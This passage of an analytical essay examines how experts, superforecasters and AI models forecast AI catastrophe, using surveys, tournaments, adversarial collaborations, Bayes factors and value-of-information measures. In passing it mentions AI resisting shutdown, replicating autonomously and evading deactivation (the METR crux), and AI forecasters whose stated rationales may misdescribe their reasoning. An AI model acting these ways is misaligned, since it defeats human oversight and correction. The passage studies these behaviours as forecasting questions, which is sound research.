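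Changing "tasks" to "occupations" had a larger effect. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but that they could do every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Respondents were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only for the questions about tasks, and were asked to think about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, only before the questions about occupations.

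These results suggest that many respondents work out a probability when asked, instead of reporting one they already hold. Asking for a prior as well would produce a second unstable number. It might still help, because if a question's wording raises the log-odds of both answers by the same number of bits, it doesn't change the difference between them, which is the weight of evidence.

Between the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys, the date for all tasks moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, it moved by 13 years. AI Impacts surveyed a new sample each time, so comparing the surveys cannot show how much new evidence moved any individual's forecast.

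### A panel that answers more than once

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the source of the expert forecasts quoted earlier, solves that problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel's members how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Each forecaster's first answer is a prior recorded at the time, and the change is the effect of nine months of news. Of these participants, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Either they drew opposite conclusions from the same news, or their answers are noisy.

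For catastrophic risk, the panel's members instead gave conditional forecasts, in the 2026 survey quoted earlier on AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These were the median expert's answers, with the unconditional forecasts that appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

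| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to count. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first, a point on which the superforecasters also disagreed with Carlsmith. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about the smaller disasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their median probability of a disaster causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts. The forecasters most often expected such events to come from errors that AI introduces into critical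 infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

### What the conditional forecasts isolate

Each expert has the same background beliefs in both scenarios, such as how hard AI is to control and how well governments respond, so the gap between their two answers shows how much the pace of progress matters to them. The gap also limits how much they should change their estimate if they are wrong about the pace. If one person held the median views, becoming certain of rapid progress would raise their risk estimate for 2100 from 5% to 10%, or 1.1 bits. Going from 10% to Irving's 50% would take another 3.2 bits, even though extinction is a much narrower outcome than the panel's catastrophe. The pace of progress therefore explains only part of the difference between the panel's estimates and those of the most worried researchers. The rest must come from beliefs about what powerful AI would do and how people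 would respond.

The risk by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, but, as with the 2050 figures discussed earlier, that ratio is not the Bayes factor for rapid progress. For illustration, if slow and rapid were the only possibilities and an expert gave rapid progress a 30% chance, their overall estimate of the risk would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. Learning that progress is rapid would raise it to 10%, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2.4. The likelihoods give the same answer, since this expert's probability of rapid progress is 68% given a catastrophe and 28% given no catastrophe.

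| Chance of rapid progress | Overall risk by 2100 | Bayes factor if rapid | Bayes factor if slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 3.9 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 4.4% | 2.4 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 7.6% | 1.4 | 0.25 |

All three rows use the panel's 2% and 10%. The five-fold ratio would be roughly the right factor only for someone who had been almost sure progress would be slow. People who expected rapid progress would change their estimates more if progress turned out to be slow than if it turned out to be rapid.

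The calculation needs each expert's own probability of rapid progress, and the panel's published figures for that have been disputed. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked which would best match reality. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, objected that the institute had reported the answers as the chance that each scenario would happen, and the institute agreed to correct its report. The commenter also suspected, with less confidence, that the answers were not probabilities at all, because the question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 30% while giving almost no chance that "rapid" would be the most common choice.

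The panel's medians can't be treated as a single forecaster's beliefs, because they come from different people. One person who considered only the slow and rapid scenarios would have to put the chance of rapid progress at 24% to match the 2030 row, 25% for 2050 and 38% for 2100, and this calculation leaves out the possibility of a moderate pace. The institute could avoid these problems by calculating a Bayes factor for each respondent and then reporting the median factor.

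*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* comes closer to reporting a prior separately. It describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The odds rise by a factor of 5.1, which is a Bayes factor if the 0.3% already allowed for the chance that AI would reach those capabilities. If the experts meant 0.3% as the risk without such AI, the factor is another comparison between two scenarios.

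Conditional forecasts also don't show whether one event causes the other. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of a bad economy that might help the Democrats win an election and then continue afterwards, so a Democratic victory would predict a bad economy without having caused it. Similarly, AI may progress rapidly in worlds where governments are already too weak to regulate it. Someone who only wants to update a forecast can ignore whether the link is causal, but a government can't assume that slowing AI down would cut the risk five-fold.

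### Whether sceptics have missed the arguments

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper on the panel's early results, attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts. The disagreement could come from different priors, different evidence or different readings of the same evidence.

One explanation for expert disagreement about AI risk is that sceptics haven't come across the main arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for signs of this in a survey of 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. Respondents rated how well they knew various concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers fell into two clusters, reflecting views of AI as either a controllable tool or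 an agent that people may be unable to control.

Only 21% of respondents had a fair or good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to resist shutdown. Those who knew it better were less likely to consider catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The difference was clearer for "scalable oversight", methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that concept, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others.

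Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments more than from rejecting them. But concern could also lead people to read about safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Field also randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the article. This counts against unfamiliarity as the explanation, though a text that takes under five minutes to read may be too short to persuade sceptics who lack only the arguments. The survey also measured agreement with statements instead of probabilities, so its results can't be used to calculate a Bayes factor for any of the texts.

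### A likelihood ratio about the audience

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, collected probabilities and report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. The respondents attended a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, Greg Kestin questioned Soares and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

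The likelihood ratio concerns the direction in which people changed their answers. Of the 35 who changed, 29 went up and 6 went down. The ratio compares a hypothesis in which each change has a 29/35 chance of being upward with one in which both directions are equally likely:

(29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6 ÷ (1/2)^35 ≈ 3,734

This is strong evidence that opinions rose during the event. It is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because a persuasive talk could produce the same result whether or not its conclusion was true. The ratio also slightly overstates the evidence, because the 29/35 used to calculate it came from the data. If every chance between 50% and 100% had been equally plausible beforehand, the Bayes factor would be about 1,200.

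The change in attendees' estimates is the relevant number for assessing the danger itself. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, or 0.4 bits. Some of that rise may be due to social pressure, since attendees had just spent an hour listening to the case for a high number, and the study had no control group.

The most informative result is that people who had heard less about the arguments beforehand raised their estimates more. Those who knew little raised them by an average of 12 percentage points, those with moderate knowledge by 10, and those who had heard a great deal by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Before the event, estimates had no significant relation to familiarity. We would expect this pattern if well-informed attendees had already counted the arguments, like Ben with his test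 results in the opening example, while newcomers had reached similar numbers without them. But firmer opinions among the well informed would produce much the same pattern. Asking attendees which arguments they had already taken into account would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Facts, forecasts and causes

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast, rather than asking people to explain their disagreements. They used several language models to break each guest's case into premises, including unstated ones, and to sort these into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. They then used the models to compare optimists with pessimists and look for "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement between the two. The comparison produced 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments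 about existential risk.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Differences in definitions account for the small remainder of the disagreement. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they expect AI to develop differently. LeCun expects gradual improvement and thinks that many good AI systems could keep a bad one in check. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that an existential failure would leave no second chance.

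Koçak and colleagues conclude that evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts over time and that research and critical tests can narrow those about causes, while disputes about definitions and values need translation or negotiation. These categories don't match the division between priors and Bayes factors. A forecast that AI will improve gradually is already a posterior. A causal belief, such as the belief that good AI systems can contain bad ones, affects both the prior probability of a catastrophe and the Bayes factor for a near miss. Two people who disagree about causes may therefore agree on all the current facts and still assign them different Bayes factors.

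The percentages need some caution because the language models compared people who had mostly never debated each other, and because each argument appears in many pairs. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how the disagreements were sorted. Still, the study finds that the central question on existential risk is whether AI is something its makers design and can anticipate, or something whose abilities emerge in ways they can't foresee. This is close to Field's distinction between tool and agent, which came from a different group of people and a different method.

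### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched in September 2026, takes its forecasts from AI models instead of people. The institute picks four of the highest-scoring models on an index of general capability. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline number is the median of the four models' forecasts.

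On 10 September the models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times the expert panel's median for a similar question, a difference of 1.6 bits. The models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), a difference of 2.4 bits. Because the median was 6%, the other two models must both have answered between 4.5% and 7.5%, so Opus 5 was well below the rest. One of those two was Fable 5.1, also from Anthropic, so models from the same company differed by a factor of at least three.

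The models also forecast how good the best AI will be in six months, and then how the risk would change if it turned out better than they expected. When each model assumed its own 75th-percentile outcome, its estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, or half a bit. This is much closer to a Bayes factor than the panel's five-fold ratio, because it is relative to the model's unconditional forecast and the probabilities are tiny. However, Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

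The best AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. This accuracy may not extend to AI risk, because both have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had. A model that generally matches superforecasters may share this bias, and the dashboard's risk figures depend partly on how fast the model expects AI to improve.

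A model's prior is even harder to identify than a person's. Its training data probably included decades of argument about AI risk and many published estimates, so its prior already reflects a great deal of evidence before it searches for more. During the search it may also find the expert panel's figures, which would make its forecast less independent of theirs. Its rationale gives reasons for the final number but omits the initial estimate, and may not accurately describe how the model reached that number.

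Models allow experiments that can't be run on a human panel. The institute could put the same question to a model many times, with and without web access, and its earlier answers would not affect later ones. If the model gave 4% without searching and 6% afterwards, the material it found would have a Bayes factor of about 1.5. The 4% would still reflect everything the model learned in training. A model trained only on text from before 2022 would come closer to Davidson's isolated observer, who knew nothing of recent progress. But older models are also weaker forecasters, so a gap between its answer and a current model's would reflect both new evidence and better reasoning.

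## Experiments that brought superforecasters and AI experts together

In surveys like the expert panel's, people give forecasts without having to defend them to anyone who disagrees. The Forecasting Research Institute has also run experiments in which superforecasters and AI experts argued about the risk for weeks or months and could revise their forecasts. If the two groups disagreed mainly because they had seen different evidence, sharing that evidence should have brought their forecasts closer together.

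### The 2022 tournament

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy once the outcome is known, which doesn't work for a question about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that such tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, tried to get around this with bonuses that could be awarded before 2100. Participants could earn them by writing persuasive rationales and by accurately predicting other participants' forecasts (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*).

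The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in various risks. They worked partly in teams and went through four stages of deliberation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says these stages were meant to reward rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The median forecasts for AI-caused extinction by 2100, quoted earlier, were 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. The experts' odds were therefore 8.1 times as high, a gap of 3.0 bits. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

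The institute reported that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Most of that contrast disappears when the gaps are measured in bits. A commenter on the announcement quotes medians of 0.55% for the nuclear experts and 0.074% for the superforecasters on extinction through nuclear war, a gap of 2.9 bits, compared with 3.0 bits for AI. Participants with high estimates for AI also tended to have high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. So a good part of the gap on AI may come from a general difference in how dangerous people think the world is, which arguments about AI would do little to change.

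### Why so few people changed their minds

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the journal version of the tournament report, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues say the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians patiently weighing weak evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be.

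Neither observation strongly favours this explanation over different priors. Two people may agree about what AI will do by 2030 but disagree about whether humanity could survive AI far more capable than itself. Even as perfect Bayesians, they would give similar short-run forecasts and very different ones for 2100. They could also argue for months without converging, since the agreement theorems assume a shared prior. The mistakes about other people's forecasts do suggest a bias, but perhaps only the common habit of assuming that others think as we do. That habit leads to larger errors for people with the highest forecasts than for people near the middle.

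Selection could also explain why the gap between the two groups' forecasts was so wide to begin with, though not why the people who stayed changed their forecasts so little. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

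The participants' limited engagement with each other explains that better. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details were forgotten, on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous members. Another had never changed their mind in a comment thread and kept wishing for calls. The two sides also doubted each other's competence. Peter McCluskey, a participant worried about AI, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. A participant who commented on the blog Astral Codex Ten complained that most of the worried camp understood machine learning only superficially and hadn't engaged with serious critics.

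The tournament's estimates may also have depended on the format of the question. In a separate survey of the public, asking for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in...") instead of a percentage lowered the estimates by six orders of magnitude, or about 20 bits. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities. But even a twentieth of the public's shift, about 1 bit, would be a third of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

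### Eight weeks with a smaller group

The institute designed its next study to address the complaint about engagement. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The organisers chose both groups for their disagreement, so the gap between them doesn't estimate the gap between experts and forecasters in general.

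The sceptics read arguments that AI poses a risk and put questions to specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

All participants forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, strictly defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

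| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

At the start, the concerned group's median odds were about 333 times the sceptics', a gap of 8.4 bits. At the end they were 208 times as high, a gap of 7.7 bits. Even this small convergence nearly disappears when means are compared instead. The gap between the means shrank by only 0.1 bits, because the sceptics' mean fell along with the concerned group's.

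The debate also didn't cause most of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI in the weeks after GPT-4 came out. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, a drop of 1.8 bits, partly because public attitudes had shifted so quickly. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had barely featured in their original reasoning. Someone who saw only the before and after numbers couldn't tell that the first forecast had moved largely because of news and the second largely because of reflection.

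At the end, the organisers asked both groups for the best arguments on each side. The summaries matched well, which is decent evidence against the idea that the groups simply didn't understand each other. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that survival requires many things to go right, even though their own list began with the argument that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Carlsmith and his critics also disagreed about which outcome should count as the default. The sceptics may therefore have understood the concerned group's arguments about AI but missed the assumption that made them seem strong.

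Other adversarial collaborations have changed more minds, though not many. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 such projects whether anyone had updated their beliefs. About 34% said someone had, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had results from a joint study to consider. The AI groups had only arguments and the news, so they looked for questions that future events would answer.

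### Value of information

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes, and about an hour on each of four questions. Nearly all would be settled by 2030. For each, participants gave the probability of the event and their probability of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then used the averaging rule described earlier to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event did *not* happen.

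To rank the cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues used *value of information* (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write out the formula:

VOI = H(p) − q × H(p if yes) − (1 − q) × H(p if no)

Here p is the current probability of catastrophe, q is the probability that the crux event happens, and H is *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty:

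H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2, H is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. These bits measure how unsure someone is, so they are different from bits of evidence, which measure how far an observation moves that person's log-odds.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show signs of copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Seeing those signs would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% (a Bayes factor of 1.56), and not seeing them would lower it to 15.7% (a Bayes factor of 0.74). Her uncertainty is 0.722 bits now and would average 0.707 bits once she knew the answer, so the question's value of information (VOI) is 0.015 bits. That is 2.1% of what she would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, and about as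 much as the concerned group's better cruxes provide.

The Bayes factor and the VOI measure different things. Suppose one person held the median sceptic's views about "escalating warning shots", two incidents by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. That person would give the incidents a 0.25% chance, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if the incidents happened. The Bayes factor is 13, but the VOI is only 0.7% of the maximum, because just 3% of this person's catastrophe risk lies in worlds where the incidents happen. Some rare events have a much higher VOI. The superforecaster in *Conditional Trees* considered an event with only a 0.5% chance, but half of that person's extinction risk depended on it, so its VOI would be about 25% of the maximum.

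VOI also depends on the prior for the catastrophe itself. Rosenberg and colleagues' two hypothetical forecasters, whose Bayes factors were about 1/5 and 3.5, have VOIs of 0.042 and 0.0075 bits respectively. The sceptic's crux has less than a fifth of the other's VOI, mainly because the sceptic's prior is 1%, which leaves little uncertainty to remove. As a share of each person's maximum VOI, however, the sceptic's crux is better, at over 9% against about 5%. Bayes factors are therefore better for comparing how strongly two people would respond to the same event, and VOI for deciding which questions are worth investigating.

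### Value of discrimination

A question can teach two people a great deal without bringing them any closer. To measure that, Rosenberg and colleagues used *value of discrimination* (VOD), the expected fall in disagreement between two people when they learn the answer. They measure disagreement by asking what each person would gain, on a logarithmic scoring rule, by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. The two gains add up to a simple product:

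D = (difference in probability) × (difference in log-odds)

VOD = D now − [w × D if yes + (1 − w) × D if no]

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux event, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means they should end up disagreeing less.

The best crux by this measure was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". It was the most convergent question for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. In Rosenberg and colleagues' worked example of a typical pair, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, Blake put the chance of such a conclusion at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%.

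| | Now | If METR finds the abilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's chance of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's chance of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake's Bayes factor | | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Yael's Bayes factor | | 1.48 | 0.81 |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Gap in bits | 7.2 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Disagreement (D) | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.33 |

Yael's factor of 1.48 is odds of 0.439 (30.5%) divided by odds of 0.297 (22.9%). On Yael's numbers, METR would find the abilities in 42% of the worlds that end in catastrophe and 28% of the others. Blake's figures are 16.5% and 15%, so for Blake the finding would be almost no evidence of catastrophe. Their compromise probability is 22%, which gives an average future disagreement of 1.55, about 5% less than today's 1.64. Measured in bits, the gap would shrink by less than 2%.

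The best near-term question anyone found would close about 5% of the gap for a typical pair. If METR finds the abilities, both people become more worried and the gap widens. The gap narrows only if METR doesn't find them and Yael becomes a little less worried.

The 5% also depends on the compromise probability. With Yael's own 31.5%, the expected disagreement stays at 1.64, so Yael should expect no convergence. With Blake's 15%, it falls by nearly 10%. This is because nobody can expect to become less worried on average. The pair converge only if dangerous abilities turn out to be less likely than Yael thinks. The effect is clearer for a more extreme pair. Riley, who was concerned, gave the METR finding a 55% chance, and Flint, a sceptic, gave it 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that this question would remove 23% of their disagreement. With Riley's own probability, it would remove about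 2%.

### Why the best crux was so weak

Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to any discovery that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that if one question could settle most of a dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The organisers asked about each event separately, so the results don't show how far participants would move if several surprising events happened together.

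Vague event descriptions also weaken the Bayes factors. Someone who expects dangerous AI may read "evades deactivation" and picture a system that defeats a government's attempts to shut it down, while a sceptic may picture a model that barely passes a laboratory test. James, a sceptic, gave roughly that reason for not worrying about the METR question, and added that a positive result would make people work harder on safety. Some of the concerned group agreed that people would respond this way and said that a positive result would make them *less* worried, because the tests would have caught the problem in time. The participants therefore disagreed in advance about what the evidence would mean, like the two forecasters considering a near miss in the earlier example.

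Better cruxes may exist, and Dai and colleagues tested whether AI models could find them, using 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket on subjects like recessions and elections. Each model proposed a crux that would resolve within a 30-day window and was scored on how far the market price moved when the crux resolved. More capable models did better, but even the best of the eight, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. Newer models may do better, but AI catastrophe has no liquid market for measuring how much a crux changes forecasts.

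### Questions that would push the groups apart

The most divisive question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of AI catastrophe. If they did, Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15%, a Bayes factor of 0.41. Claire, a sceptic, would keep her estimate at 0.0000001%, a Bayes factor of 1. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to say this. If they don't, Riley's estimate would rise to 33.8% and the disagreement with Claire would grow.

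Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about alignment researchers. This is reasonable if people you trust are likely to change their minds only for good reasons. But an expert's announcement may then be strong evidence to one group and worthless to the other, and publishing more expert opinions won't change that. Gus, a sceptic, wasn't sure why alignment researchers changing their minds should convince him if they didn't convince him now. He said it would depend on their reasons.

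The two groups also disagreed about whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Participants were divided about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe too, but not along group lines. Ten of the 22 said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some took explosive growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had managed to control it. Finding out who was right about growth would therefore not settle whether it was good news.

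### What the groups started from

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the gap to the two views of history described earlier. The sceptics see a history of slow change, while the concerned group focuses on what happened to species that met a more intelligent one. Facts can change what people conclude from either view. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arose. Blake used the same comparison to argue for the sceptics, saying that people kill cockroaches in their homes but no society has tried to kill them all.

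The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. A sceptic thinks people can produce a persuasive multi-step argument almost as easily for a false claim about the future as for a true one, so for the sceptic, hearing such an argument has a Bayes factor near 1.

Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about whether this is a real difference in outlook. One suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can just point to the historical record. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and the failure of this one to persuade a group of good forecasters is further evidence that it is wrong too. The same commenter also asked whether concerned people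 trust such arguments on other subjects. If they do so only for AI, they may be making a special exception for an idea they like. Researchers could check this, and measure how often multi-step arguments about the future have come true, without waiting for 2100.

None of this gives the participants' priors as numbers, because nobody asked what they would have believed before seeing the evidence they already had. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that people in policy debates rarely state the belief they are starting from, and that the institute wanted to make those beliefs clear. The tournament and the collaboration made participants' current beliefs clear, but these are posteriors. The conditional forecasts show how people would respond to evidence that hasn't arrived yet.

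This leaves the source of the 7.7-bit gap open, and the published forecasts are consistent with at least two explanations. If, before the deep learning advances of the 2010s, the median sceptic would have said 0.01% and the median concerned participant 1%, then the sceptic has since moved by 3.6 bits and the concerned participant by 4.6. In that case they interpreted the evidence similarly, and most of the gap was there at the start. If both would have said 0.12%, the whole gap comes from how they interpreted the evidence.

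The sceptics' earlier views are partly on record, because all 11 had estimated the risk of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament, which closed a month before ChatGPT appeared. Comparing those estimates with their forecasts from April 2023 would show roughly how much their views had changed, though the later question also counted a permanent collapse. Most of the concerned group had not taken part in the tournament and would have had to reconstruct their earlier views from memory.

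### Agreement over a thousand years

The gap shrank when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being.

| When a bad outcome occurs | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

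The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Widening the definition reduces the gap for this century from 7.7 bits to 2.7. Extending the period to 3023 reduces it to 0.6, with the sceptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. So a large part of the disagreement is about whether AI would kill *everyone*, and much of the rest is about when things would go wrong.

The groups agreed that AI would probably surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the sceptics didn't expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the concerned group expected that by 2045. Sceptics explained the gap by citing a long tail of tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and the possibility that society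 would choose not to deploy powerful AI. They gave that last possibility about a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 4%. Good Judgment's superforecasters had likewise accepted most of Carlsmith's technical premises but doubted the later steps of his argument.

The final version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Its abstract, available on Philip Eyrikson Tetlock's Wharton School page, covers two studies and states more bluntly than the 2024 report did that neither group changed its long-term risk estimates. Both groups did commit in advance to cruxes that would sway them by 2030. The groups' differences again shrank as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond, where both put the risk of extremely bad outcomes at 30–40%. The abstract leaves open whether other experts, or people arguing about other subjects, would behave the same way.

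The two groups agree on the total, though possibly for different reasons. A sceptic who expects trouble in the 2700s is leaving several centuries for somebody to possibly fix the problem. Policy for this decade depends much more on the first row of the table.

### Who has been right so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

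| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Evidence favouring the experts (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 |

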